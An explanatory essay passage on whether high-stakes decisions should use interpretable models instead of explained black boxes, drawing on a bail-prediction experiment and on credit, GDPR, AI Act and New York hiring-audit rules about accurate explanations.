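In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that for important decisions, developers should build models that people can understand directly, such as short lists of rules or simple scoring systems, rather than add separate explanations to complicated models. Her reason is that an explanation is sometimes wrong unless it matches the complicated model everywhere, in which case the model is unnecessary. She also disputes that understandable models must be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-structured features.

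Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment supports part of her case, although they didn't design it for that purpose. Only 9.1% of the participants who read the classifier's actual rules, where they could see that it used race and gender, would have deployed it. A defendant can also apply published rules to his own record and check whether they produce the decision he received, which a list of attributions doesn't let him do.

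The usual objection to using readable models instead is that complex models are often more accurate. Lakkaraju and Bastani themselves write that neural networks and random forests typically perform better, which makes them preferable in many situations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg add that companies would strongly resist publishing models that are valuable intellectual property. A regulator can test the accuracy objection by asking the company to compare its model with the best readable alternative on the same data. If the difference is negligible, the case for the complex model is weak.

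However, readable rules don't make a model fair. Suppose a court adopted the most persuasive explanation in the bail experiment as its actual model. The rules would not mention race or gender, but they would give 98.2% of defendants the same result as the biased classifier. In the experiment, 88% of the participants who saw these rules were willing to deploy the model behind them. If the model is interpretable, nobody has to check whether a separate explanation matches it, but somebody still has to compare outcomes between groups and ask which features stand in for race.

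### What the law requires

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. Its official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A lender that copies false reasons from a SHAP report can break the rules even if the software ran correctly. But Regulation B doesn't require an independent test of the reasons before the lender sends them.

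The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people subject to certain fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a February 2025 case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form that person can understand. A complex formula is not enough, but describing how different data would have changed the result might be. The company must give any information it claims is a trade secret to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much of it the person may see.

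The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems. The person or organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

These provisions require an explanation, and in some cases an accurate one, but not a routine test of whether it matches the model. Shamsabadi and colleagues observed in 2022 that European rules also left open what counts as a valid explanation, so companies could choose one that suited them. The 2025 judgment narrows that freedom but doesn't specify a method, such as SHAP, or a minimum fidelity.

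Audits required by law usually don't cover a model's explanations. New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools requires an independent bias audit, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups or how it scores them. An employer can meet that requirement without anyone checking the reasons it gives to candidates.
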